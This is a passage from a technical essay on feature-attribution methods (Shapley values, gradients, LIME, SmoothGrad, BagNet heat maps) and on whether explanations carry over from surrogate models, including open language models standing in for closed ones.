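| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
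| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The scores now sum to 0.5, which is the output of 1 minus the average output of 0.5. Where XOR outputs 0, as at (1, 1), both scores are −0.25. Replacing a missing input with values drawn from its own distribution, regardless of the other inputs, is also called using a marginal baseline.

The equal split reflects the fact that knowing only one of XOR's inputs does not help predict the output. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) proves the corresponding fact for three inputs. If all values are equally likely, leaving out any one input makes the average output exactly 1/2, whatever the other two are. Only the complete triplet carries information about the output, and each input's Shapley value is a third of the difference between the output and 1/2, which is ±1/6.

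The marginal baseline also gives AND and OR different scores at (1, 1), 0.375 and 0.125 respectively. The scores differ because AND outputs 1 for only one of the four inputs, so its output at (1, 1) is further above its average. This difference doesn't detect interactions, since the additive function $0.75x_1 + 0.75x_2 - 0.5$ has the same output as AND at (1, 1), the same average output and the same scores.

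The attributions also depend on the baseline, and no baseline is neutral. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey compare a baseline of (0, 0), which gives 0.5 to each input, with a baseline of (1, 0), which gives everything to $x_2$.

### Raw gradients separate the four functions, but not reliably

A raw gradient has no baseline, and its values need not sum to any particular total. The table compares it with the other scores at (1, 1) for the formulas above and for a plain average of the two inputs. Each score applies to both inputs, and $R^2$ is for a linear surrogate fitted to the four masks with equal weights.

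| Function | Shapley and integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | Shapley, marginal baseline | Raw gradient | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AND | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1 | 2/3 |
| OR | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 2/3 |
| XOR | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | 0 |

AND, OR and XOR have different gradients near (1, 1). Lowering one input of AND lowers the output by the same amount, lowering one input of OR has no effect because the other input is enough, and lowering one input of XOR raises the output.

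Gradients can even distinguish B from C. Let $r_i$ and $b_i$ be the amounts of red and blue in cell $i$, and write the classifiers as

$$B = (r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + r_4)(b_1 + b_2 + b_3 + b_4), \qquad C = r_1b_2 + r_2b_3 + r_3b_4.$$

On red-blue-empty-empty, the gradient of B is 1 for both colours in all four cells, since adding a little of either colour to any cell would raise B's output equally. The gradient of C is 1 for red in cell 1 and blue in cell 2, and 0 for everything else. Masking cannot produce this information because it never adds colour to an empty cell. Integrated gradients with an empty baseline discard it because they always give an empty cell a score of 0. For both classifiers, they give the red cell and the blue cell 0.5 each.

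Unfortunately, the raw gradient depends on how a classifier treats half-coloured tiles, which no tile image contains. Replacing every $r_i$ and $b_i$ in the two formulas by its square leaves the outputs of B and C unchanged on every tile image, since 0 and 1 are their own squares. But it makes their gradients identical, with 2 for red in cell 1, 2 for blue in cell 2 and 0 elsewhere. A trained network's behaviour between the images it has seen may be just as arbitrary.

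Methods also commonly disagree outside toy examples. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The table shows that methods can disagree even when every calculation is exact.

### The defence that smooth functions are nearly linear close by

Defenders of additive explanations can reply that a local explanation only needs to hold near one input, and that almost any smooth function looks like a straight line or a flat plane from close enough. An interaction then does little harm. The product $x_1x_2$ shows why. Changing the inputs from 1 to $1 + h_1$ and $1 + h_2$ gives

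$$(1 + h_1)(1 + h_2) = 1 + h_1 + h_2 + h_1h_2.$$

The gradient accounts for every term except $h_1h_2$, which shrinks faster than the others. If both inputs fall by 0.1, the output is 0.81 and the gradient predicts 0.80.

Calculus extends this to other functions. If the gradient of $f$ never changes faster than at some rate $L$, then

$$\big|f(x + h) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)\cdot h\big| \le \tfrac{L}{2}\,\|h\|^2,$$

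where $\|h\|$ is the length of the step. The defence is therefore correct for sufficiently short steps. It applies to an actual explanation only if the classifier has a reasonably small $L$, the user wants to know about changes that are short compared with $1/L$, and the method examines changes of that size.

Masking breaks the last two conditions. Removing both inputs from the product means $h_1 = h_2 = -1$, where the gradient predicts −1 but the true output is 0. With text, no smaller step is possible, because no sentence lies a tenth of the way from "not good" to "good". A network converts words into lists of numbers, which one can blend, but the blends don't correspond to any text a user could write.

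Swapping parts moves the image even further than masking them. Suppose each tile is one pixel, with amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1, and empty cells are black. Masking one tile moves the image a distance of 1, and masking both moves it about 1.41. Swapping them moves it a distance of 2, because each cell loses one colour and gains another. Any neighbourhood of pixel values wide enough to include the swapped image therefore also includes the blank one. In a photograph, moving an object by even a single pixel can completely change the values along a sharp edge.

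### The neighbourhood decides the answer

LIME makes its surrogate local by giving less weight to masks that remove more parts. Suppose the weight is multiplied by $q$ for each part removed. In the two-input examples, LIME without its sparsity penalty then gives each input a score of exactly $1/(1+q)$ for AND, $q/(1+q)$ for OR, and $(q-1)/(1+q)$ for XOR.

| Function at (1, 1) | Equal weights ($q = 1$) | Fewer distant masks ($q = 0.25$) | Limit as $q$ approaches 0 |
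|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AND | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| OR | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | −0.6 | −1 |

With equal weights, an input of AND and an input of OR have the same score. A narrow neighbourhood changes the score to nearly 1 for AND and nearly 0 for OR. It also improves the fit for AND, with a weighted $R^2$ of 0.89 at $q = 0.25$. But in the limit the scores describe only the removal of one input at a time. Using them to predict the removal of both inputs of AND would give −1, so that prediction gets worse as the local fit improves.

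Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, showed how much this choice matters for trained classifiers. For tabular data, LIME normally draws its samples from a normal distribution fitted to the whole data set, regardless of which input is being explained, and then gives more weight to samples near that input. Laugel and colleagues argue that this lets features that matter across the whole data set hide those that matter near one input.

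A decision tree classifies an input through a sequence of tests on single features, such as whether income is above some threshold. One experiment used a random forest, which combines the votes of many such trees, trained on 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents. LIME produced nearly the same straight boundary for three points in different parts of the data, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each. For these points, LIME's surrogate models matched the forest less well in a small region around each point than in a large one.

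Narrowing LIME's weights raised average local fidelity from 0.89 to 0.96 on the crescents, but helped much less on most other data sets, such as the credit data, where it rose from 0.67 to 0.70. Laugel and colleagues raised fidelity further by moving the neighbourhood. Their method searches outward from the input for the nearest point that the classifier assigns to the other class, then fits the surrogate to samples around that point. Local fidelity was 0.97 on the crescents and 0.85 on the credit data with this method.

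A classifier that reports only a class label gives the same label to everything close enough to a typical input. A surrogate fitted there would be constant and perfectly accurate, and all its scores would be zero. A smaller neighbourhood is therefore not always better, because the scores can explain the decision only if the neighbourhood reaches the boundary. Their remedy of centring it on the nearest boundary point suits a refused loan applicant who wants to know what small change would have led to approval, but is less suitable for a regulator who wants to know how the classifier treats applicants in general.

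### Smoothing changes the function that the gradient describes

Image classifiers raise a further problem for the defence because their gradients can change abruptly. Many use a component called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A network of such components is exactly linear within small regions of input space, but its slope jumps from one region to the next. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) attribute the grainy look of gradient heat maps to these jumps.

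Several popular methods produce cleaner maps by smoothing. SmoothGrad, for instance, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the gradients. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that the result is the gradient of a smoother surrogate $\tilde f$, and they define the "explanation gap" as the total squared difference between the two gradients:

$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int \big\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\big\|^2\,dx.$$

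A plain gradient has a gap of 0 by definition, because it involves no surrogate. For most other methods the surrogate is only implicit, so nobody can compute the gap directly. Mehrpanah and colleagues instead measure how much a method changes the heat map's graininess, given by its average spatial frequency.

On a convolutional network with ReLUs, trained on the Imagenette photographs, the plain gradient had a graininess of 0.390 in the paper's units. SmoothGrad reduced this by an estimated 0.104, to 0.286. On a network trained with a smoothed version of the ReLU, the plain gradient had a graininess of only 0.202, and SmoothGrad reduced it by just 0.005. On this measure, a smoother network allows a clean map without a surrogate. But this requires training a different classifier, so it helps a developer who is choosing what to train more than a user who needs an explanation of an existing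 network.

Graininess is also a rough substitute for the gap, because two equally grainy maps can highlight different parts of an image. Integrated gradients changed the graininess of the ReLU network's maps by only 0.007, but this small change does not show that they give nearly the same explanation as the raw gradient. For AND and OR, the two methods differ by 0.5 for each input.

The local-linearity defence leaves a choice between two kinds of error. The plain gradient is exact, but for a ReLU network it may hold only for tiny changes to the input. A smoothed gradient summarises a wider region, but the network isn't linear over that region, and the average hides how the gradient varies within it.

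### Which functions an explanation rules out

We can also judge an explanation by what it lets a user infer. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, start with the set $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the target could be, given what the user already knows. The prediction at an input $x_0$ narrows this set to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the functions that give the same output there. The explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the functions that also receive the same explanation at $x_0$.

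If the user knows only that the target is one of A, B, C and D, an output of 1 on red-blue-empty-empty is consistent with all four. Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 exclude none of them, which makes this explanation "trivial" in the terms of Günther and colleagues. Adding the $R^2$ of the equally weighted surrogate would narrow the set to either A and D or B and C.

Excluding a few functions isn't enough for Günther and colleagues, who call an explanation informative only if it makes the remaining set less complex. They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw $n$ random inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, give each a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and find the function in the set that agrees best with those labels. The average agreement is the Rademacher complexity:

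$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\sigma_1 g(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n g(x_n)}{n}\Big].$$

An explanation is informative if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$. The answer therefore depends on what the user already knew.

| Explanation | What the target could be | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A linear function with bounded coefficients | Yes |
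| Gradient | A differentiable function that stays within a small distance of a linear one | No |
| Gradient | Any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1 | No |
| Gradient | A function whose gradient is bounded and changes at a bounded rate | Yes |
| Gradient | A decision tree of depth 3 | No |
| Shapley values | A decision tree of any depth | No |
| Shapley values | An additive model whose separate functions are decision trees of any depth | No |
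| Shapley values | A decision tree of limited depth | Yes, if $n$ is large enough |

For differentiable functions, one can take the function that best fits the random labels and bend it in a tiny region around $x_0$ until its gradient there matches the target's. If the region is small enough to contain none of the random inputs, the function fits the labels as well as before. Requiring the gradient to match therefore excludes many functions without making the remaining set any less flexible. The same argument covers functions that are linear except for tiny, steep wiggles. This is a problem for the local-linearity defence, because a target can be almost exactly additive overall and still have a gradient at $x_0$ that reflects only a wiggle. Limiting the slope does not prevent this unless one also limits how fast the slope changes, which is the role of $L$ in the error bound.

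Shapley values are much less local, so the same method does not work on them. Günther and colleagues instead observe that $d$ scores give only $d$ equations for the value function's $2^d - 1$ unknown averages. With a marginal baseline, the scores at $x_0$ depend only on the target's overall average and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one exact value with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can fit any finite set of random labels in tiny regions that avoid all those inputs, and use the rest of the input space to satisfy the equations.

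The result holds for additive models even though Shapley values are exactly right for them. If the target is a sum of functions $f_j(x_j)$, the score of part $j$ with a marginal baseline is $f_j(x_j)$ minus its average. But if $f_j$ can be any tree, we can't infer its value at one point from its value at another. An explanation can therefore give every part's contribution to one prediction correctly and still support no inference about the next input. D is a small example, since we can't infer anything about red in cell 2 from a score of 0.5 for red in cell 1.

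### What restores informativeness, and how far the theory reaches

A developer can make the explanations informative by guaranteeing a property of the classifier, such as limited tree depth or a slowly changing gradient, or by guaranteeing that the explanation changes slowly throughout a stated region around the input. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient with the second guarantee is informative even when the user knows only that the classifier is differentiable and has bounded slopes. Explanations that describe a whole region can also be informative with fewer assumptions. For example, a rule such as "income above this level and debt below that one", guaranteed to give the same class wherever it applies, is informative even for trees of any depth if it covers a region with positive probability.

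Günther and colleagues develop their framework for tabular data, where each input is a row of numerical features. They say the results also apply to images, because an image is a list of numbers, but they do not study particular kinds of data. Their proof for Shapley values on deep trees assumes continuous features, for which two random inputs almost never share an exact value. Stored pixels commonly take only 256 levels, and words or tiles are simply present or absent, so shared values are common and the proof does not apply without changes. In fact, they show that Shapley values are informative if the target is constant on the cells of a known grid and $n$ is large enough.

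Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations without guarantees from the developer are hard to accept for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses. That conclusion is strongest when the user knows almost nothing about the classifier, for example only that it is differentiable. Training may produce only a small and relatively well-behaved subset of the differentiable classifiers, although someone would have to show this for the classifier in question. Their definition of an informative explanation also doesn't distinguish degrees. Even a barely detectable reduction in complexity counts as informative, and they leave measuring the size of the reduction to future work.

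### When a complete attribution is no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, study a narrower kind of inference, in which a user must use the attribution to decide between two claims about the target's behaviour, such as whether raising a feature a little would raise or lower the output. The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is linear if its attribution for the sum of two models equals the sum of their separate attributions.

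If the inputs are also continuous and the set of possible models is moderately rich, no decision rule based on such an attribution can guarantee better results than random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues note that neural networks easily meet the richness condition. The theorem concerns guarantees over the whole set of possible models, so it does not imply that Shapley values mislead users about every network.

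The theorem does not cover the tile classifiers, because tiles are not continuous, but these classifiers illustrate "random guessing." Suppose a user must decide from the Shapley values alone whether swapping the tiles would change the output. B and C have identical values, so the user must answer "yes" equally often for both. A user who answers "yes" 70% of the time is right 70% of the time for C and 30% for B. The two rates always sum to 100%, as they would if the user flipped a biased coin.

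This kind of failure can occur without interactions or arrangement, even with a single input. The functions $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 4x^2$ both equal 0 at $x = 0$ and 0.5 at $x = 0.5$. With a baseline of 0, any complete method must therefore give the input a score of 0.5 for both functions at $x = 0.5$, even though a small increase in $x$ from there raises $f$ and lowers $g$.

The raw gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In this example it is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, which gives the right answer for both. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients give the right answer to such questions if the change is small enough, so the local-linearity defence holds in that case. For larger changes, they show that a user who can query the model often enough can get the answer by evaluating it directly. One extra evaluation is enough in this example, since at $x = 0.51$ the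 output of $f$ has risen to 0.51 and that of $g$ has fallen to about 0.49.

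## Explaining one classifier through a simpler one

All the explanations so far approximate the target model around a particular input. Another approach is to train a second classifier that is simple enough to explain exactly, and use its explanations for the target. Brendel and Bethge's BagNets, which add up evidence from small patches, are a useful test case because their own explanations involve no approximation. If a BagNet's explanation misleads a user about another network, the error must come from applying it to that network.

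### The heat map of a BagNet

A BagNet is a modified version of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. In ResNet-50, many layers combine neighbouring positions, so the final features can depend on most of the image. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of the three-by-three filters with one-by-one filters, which do not combine positions. Each final feature then depends only on a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image.

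For each patch $x_p$, the network computes 2,048 features, and a linear classifier converts them into a score $e_c(x_p)$, the evidence for class $c$. The logit for the class is the average over all $P$ patches:

$$f_c(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} e_c(x_p).$$

The heat map shows each $e_c(x_p)$ at the position of its patch. It needs no baseline, masks or surrogate, and its average is the logit. Class activation maps, an older kind of heat map, look similar, but Brendel and Bethge point out that the features behind them come from the whole image, so a bright spot doesn't show which pixels produced it.

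A BagNet's map doesn't show why a patch scores highly, but users can look at the patch. Brendel and Bethge collected the highest-scoring patches for several classes in ImageNet, the set of labelled photographs on which they trained the networks. For the tench, a fish, these patches often show fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs tend to hold the fish up. For book jackets they mostly show text, so BagNets confuse book jackets with printed T-shirts and websites.

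The exact amount of evidence in each patch has little effect on BagNet's accuracy. Brendel and Bethge replaced every value in the evidence maps of the 33-pixel BagNet with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. At some thresholds, top-five accuracy stayed within 3 or 4 percentage points of the original, so counting the patches above the threshold works nearly as well as adding up their exact values.

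A developer who can accept the 33-pixel BagNet's top-five accuracy of 87.6% can use it as the classifier and explain its decisions exactly. But if another network makes the decisions, someone has to check whether it also relies on the fingers.

### Similar outputs and scrambled images

Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with VGG-16, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, convolutional networks introduced between 2014 and 2016, so their findings are about networks of that period.

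Brendel and Bethge first compared BagNet's logits with VGG-16's. The correlation was 0.70 for 9-pixel patches, 0.79 for 17-pixel patches and 0.88 for 33-pixel patches. Squaring these values shows that a rescaled BagNet reproduces 49%, 62% and 77% of the variation in VGG-16's logits. BagNet-33 and the standard networks also tended to do well or badly on the same classes. Brendel and Bethge treat the correlation as only a first hint, because it does not show how either network reaches its decision.

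They also tested whether VGG-16 ignores how local features are arranged, as a BagNet does. Because overlapping patches can't be cleanly rearranged, they used texture synthesis, which generates a new image in which a network's hidden features have the same overall statistics as in the original, without fixing where they occur. People find many of the resulting images hard to recognise because the global shape is gone. VGG-16 scored 90.1% on the original images and 79.4% on the texturised ones.

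Brendel and Bethge conclude that VGG-16 relies on the statistics of local features and not on global shape. That seems broadly right for this network, but its error rate more than doubled, from 9.9% to 20.6%. Features in the deeper layers also cover large regions, so matching their statistics may preserve some of the arrangement within those regions. The experiment could not include ResNets and DenseNets because the algorithm does not work well for them. Later experiments have tested shape against texture more directly.

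### Masking regions together and separately

If a network adds up local evidence, masking several regions at once should lower a logit by the sum of the separate drops. Let $\delta_i$ be the change to the image that masks region $i$. For a BagNet,

$$f(x) - f\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big[f(x) - f(x + \delta_i)\big],$$

provided that the regions are more than one patch width apart. The left side is the drop when all the regions disappear together, and the right side adds the drops from masking them one at a time.

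To test other networks against this equation, Brendel and Bethge divided each image into a grid of squares. They took every second square in every second row, about a quarter of the image, and replaced these squares with their average colours, first one at a time and then all at once. They then correlated the two sides of the equation and repeated the test with squares of different sizes. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Interactions were stronger in the deeper and more accurate networks, so the additive picture may not hold for later ones.

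With two regions, the right side minus the left side is the second difference $\Delta$. On red-blue-empty-empty, both sides equal 1 for A and D, while for B and C the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. The equation therefore detects the interaction in B and C. D satisfies the equation even though its output depends on how the tiles are arranged, because masking never moves a tile.

The correlation is also a weaker test than the equation. Suppose the tiles vary in colour strength, and B outputs the product $rb$ of the red and blue strengths. The left side is then $rb$ and the right side $2rb$ on every image, so the equation always fails but the correlation is 1. A high correlation means that the separate effects predict the joint effect after rescaling, which can be true even when there are interactions.

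### Masking the patches that matter to a BagNet

The comparison most relevant to explanation applied the BagNets' heat maps to the other networks. Brendel and Bethge divided each image into squares 8 pixels wide, masked the 100 squares that a heat map ranked highest (about 13% of the image), and recorded the probability the target network still gave to its leading class. A lower probability means that the heat map highlighted regions that mattered more to the target network.

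They compared the BagNet maps with four attribution methods applied to the target network itself: the input gradient, integrated gradients, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT. The last two pass the output backward through the network using special rules.

| Heat map | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.369 | 0.528 | 0.602 | 0.589 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.250 | 0.492 | 0.580 | 0.515 |
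| ε-LRP | 0.326 | 0.545 | 0.614 | 0.571 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.162 | 0.379 | 0.479 | 0.423 |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 0.158 | 0.281 | 0.394 | 0.339 |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 0.151 | 0.263 | 0.371 | 0.326 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 0.193 | 0.291 | 0.393 | 0.359 |

Although the four other methods had full access to the target and the BagNet maps had none, the BagNet maps did better in every comparison except one, where DeepLIFT beat the 33-pixel BagNet on VGG-16.

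It also shows that similar outputs don't guarantee similar important patches. The 33-pixel BagNet has the logits closest to VGG-16's, but its map was the worst of the three BagNets' maps at identifying the squares that VGG-16 needed. This may be entirely because maps built from larger patches are blurrier.

The maps may also transfer so well simply because most of the evidence in a BagNet map lies on the object, around its outline or on features such as eyes and legs. Covering those regions should reduce any accurate classifier's performance, whether it adds up evidence from the patches or checks how they fit together.

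### From shared patches to shared reasons

Someone who uses a BagNet heat map to explain VGG-16's decision about a photograph of a tench needs four premises:

1. The heat map correctly describes how the BagNet reached its decision.
2. The BagNet and VGG-16 give similar outputs on ordinary images.
3. Masking the patches that matter to the BagNet also lowers VGG-16's score.
4. Two classifiers with similar outputs and similar important patches use those patches in the same way.

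The conclusion is that VGG-16 also added up separate pieces of local evidence, including the fingers. Brendel and Bethge claim only that many networks trained on ImageNet follow "at least in part" a similar strategy.

The first premise is true by construction. The second and third are measured results that hold fairly well on average but may not hold for a particular image of a tench. The argument fails at the fourth premise, because no experiment with ordinary and masked images can establish it.

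The tile classifiers give a counterexample. Suppose A is the simple classifier, C is the target, and the only images in use are red-blue-empty-empty and the empty row. A and C give the same output on both images. Masking either tile lowers both scores, and masking an empty cell changes neither. The first three premises are true, but A ignores the order of the tiles, while C depends on it. A user who trusted A's explanation would wrongly expect C to accept blue-red-empty-empty.

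If VGG-16's score for "tench" falls when someone covers the fingers in a photograph, its output on that photograph depends on something in that region. The test doesn't show whether the fingers would affect the score without a fish above them, or if they were elsewhere in the picture.

Training the simple classifier to imitate the target, rather than directly on ImageNet as Brendel and Bethge trained BagNets, does not reliably establish even the second premise. This method is called knowledge distillation, and the target and its imitator are called the "teacher" and "student". *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that students can make very different predictions from their teachers even when they have the capacity to match them perfectly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, adding synthetic images to the training data brought students closer to their teachers but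 made them less accurate on the test set.

Perfect agreement on ordinary images would not supply the fourth premise either. *Good Teachers Explain* (2024) treats agreement with the teacher and use of the teacher's features as two separate aims. One of its tests takes a student trained by a teacher that ignores backgrounds and shows it images in which the usual pairing of class and background is reversed. A student that had learned to use the background would match its teacher in training but fail this test.

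### Open language models as stand-ins for closed ones

Researchers now commonly make the same inference with language models. Methods such as LIME can need thousands of queries for one reliable explanation, so *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) proposes explaining expensive models through cheaper ones. Many companies keep the internals of their models private, so outside researchers study open models and hope the findings apply to the private ones.

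In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how well explanations carry over between eleven models: four versions each of Llama and Qwen 2.5, plus GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The results do not cover the GPT-5 and Claude families, which include the newest closed models, because their providers do not release the output probabilities that the method requires.

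Most of the results come from BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. A model's prediction on a prompt $x$ is its log-odds,

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true} \mid x) - \log P(\text{false} \mid x),$$

and the attribution of a sentence is the change in log-odds when Chlenski and colleagues delete it, $\Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x_{\setminus i})$. For a surrogate $S$ and a target $T$, they define two kinds of fidelity as squared correlations:

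$$F_{\text{pred}} = r^2(\ell_S, \ell_T), \qquad F_{\text{attr}} = r^2(\Delta\ell_S, \Delta\ell_T).$$

The first compares predictions on 3,270 prompts. The second compares the effects of 27,516 deletions, including those of the question and of sentences in the instructions. Chlenski and colleagues also compared internal quantities for five open models.

| What they compared | Median $r^2$ between two models |
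|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.718 |
| Effect of deleting a sentence | 0.451 |
| Effect of deleting a word | 0.168 |
| Average attention to each sentence (open models) | 0.904 |
| Size of the internal change after a deletion (open models) | 0.843 |
| Alignment of that change with the answer (open models) | 0.201 |

Attribution fidelity was lower than prediction fidelity for all 55 pairs of models. It was lower in 360 of 385 comparisons across this test setting and six others. Noise does not explain the gap, because repeated runs showed that even the noisiest pair could have reached an attribution fidelity of 0.913.

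The internal comparisons show how models can look alike and still respond differently. Just before it answers, a language model has condensed the prompt into a long list of numbers, $z$. The log-odds are the product of $z$ with a fixed direction $v$, so deleting a sentence changes them by

$$\Delta\ell = \Delta z \cdot v = \|\Delta z\|\,\|v\|\cos(\Delta z, v).$$

The models largely agreed on how far each deletion moved $z$, but much less on whether it moved $z$ towards "true" or "false". Some of the agreement on distance arises only because deleting an instruction moves every model's $z$ a long way. For deletions of passage sentences alone, agreement on distance falls from 0.843 to 0.599.

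Attention weights, which record how heavily a model weights each word in its internal calculations, were even more alike across models. Yet one model's average attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that neither similar predictions nor similar internals imply similar attributions.

Two reasonably accurate models both have high log-odds when the correct answer is "true" and low log-odds when it is "false", which raises the correlation between their predictions. Attributions are differences between two log-odds for the same question, so most of this shared effect cancels. The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 therefore does not mean that models generally agree more on answers than on reasons. Among prompts whose correct answer is "true", prediction fidelity was 0.498 and attribution fidelity was 0.428. Among those whose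 correct answer is "false", they were 0.407 and 0.429. When Chlenski and colleagues also required both models to be right, prediction fidelity fell to about 0.2 and attribution fidelity was between 0.5 and 0.56.

Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs, its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was 0.94, so the model with the most similar predictions usually had the most similar attributions too. But high prediction fidelity does not guarantee that the attributions are similar enough.

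### When the stand-in works

Chlenski and colleagues also looked for prompts on which an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, could explain GPT-4o. They ranked prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. The two models had the same most influential sentence on 82% of prompts in the top third, compared with 47% of the rest. In the top third, guessing would identify GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would identify it 63% of the time. Ranking prompts by Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help find prompts where the models agreed.

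The method works mainly when Qwen answers "true", because a passage usually states a true claim in one sentence. A claim is often false because of what the passage leaves out, and deleting a single sentence can't reveal an omission. The method also does poorly on the target's mistakes. When one of the six targets tested answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, they shared a top sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, even in Qwen's top third. An auditor trying to explain a closed model's mistake therefore learns little from an open model that got the answer right.

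High attribution fidelity also would not show that two classifiers match in interaction or arrangement dependence. On red-blue-empty-empty, removing one part at a time gives scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 for A and D, and 1, 1, 0 and 0 for B and C. Squared correlation ignores scale, so any two of the four tile classifiers have an attribution fidelity of 1 on this image. They would pass the stricter of the two tests although they differ in both interaction and arrangement dependence.

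### Accurate models that give different explanations

Similar disagreements occur with much simpler models. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree-based model and one linear model, logistic regression, on 24 data sets of numerical and categorical features. Average accuracy ranged from 79.2% for logistic regression to 82.7% for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. He then compared the models' Shapley values by rank correlation, using only the test cases on which all five models predicted the same class (68.3% on average).

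The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. The disagreement extended to the top-ranked features, with 76.8% of pairs differing in at least one of their top three. On COMPAS, a data set about predicting whether defendants will reoffend, the leading feature for defendants both models rated high-risk was prior convictions in XGBoost and age in logistic regression.

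Thackshanaramana attributes the gap between tree-based and linear models to interactions. A linear model is additive, so each feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature. A tree-based model can learn that education matters more for people with experience, so its Shapley value for education also depends on experience. He argues that if the true relationship contains such an interaction, the gap will remain no matter how much data one collects.

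A second experiment, which trained every model on the same data, seems to support this account. Rank correlation averaged 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression but exactly 1 between two runs of XGBoost with different random seeds. The perfect score is weak evidence because XGBoost does no random sampling by default, so a new seed may rebuild the same model. The five-model study offers a fairer comparison between XGBoost and LightGBM, a close relative, which had a correlation of 0.734.

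A third experiment included neural networks.

| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |

Two neural networks disagreed almost as often as models from different classes, so the paper's title is too strong. Thackshanaramana calls this result a limitation of his account and suspects that training from different random starting points leads networks to different solutions. Part of the gap between trees and linear models may come from the explanation algorithms, since he used KernelSHAP for logistic regression and TreeSHAP for the trees. With LIME, the gap in average correlation was only 0.078, compared with 0.261 for Shapley values.

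The central finding holds whatever causes the disagreement. Two models make the "same prediction" here if they assign the same class label, even if one gives it a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.99. Because the models are different functions, an explanation can be right about one and wrong about the other. A defendant whom the court assessed with logistic regression should not receive an explanation of XGBoost's prediction.

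*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for equally accurate models that reach the same decision from different features. It cautions that low agreement between attributions does not conclusively show that the models work by different causal mechanisms. High agreement is also inconclusive, since even A and B have identical Shapley values on red-blue-empty-empty.

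Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score to warn users about unstable cases. The score is the average rank correlation between the explanations of several models that make the same prediction. When the score for four models was above 0.7, their explanation agreed with that of a fifth model 89.2% of the time. When it was below 0.5, they agreed 34.1% of the time. He took the thresholds from the same data, so they may not suit other applications. The score also measures only agreement among models, and an explanation they agree on can still be wrong about the particular model that made the decision.

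### A close fit can miss what makes a network accurate

A surrogate can also match a network closely and miss the part of its behaviour that matters for the task. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied this with regression networks, which predict a number instead of a class. He measured how well the best linear surrogate $g$ fits a network $f$ across a whole data set and called the result the linearity score:

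$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}.$$

The $R^2$ of the linear surrogate, with the network's outputs as the target, is near 1 when the network is almost linear. It was −0.01 for a network trained on the curve $x\sin(x)$ between −4 and 4, which no straight line fits.

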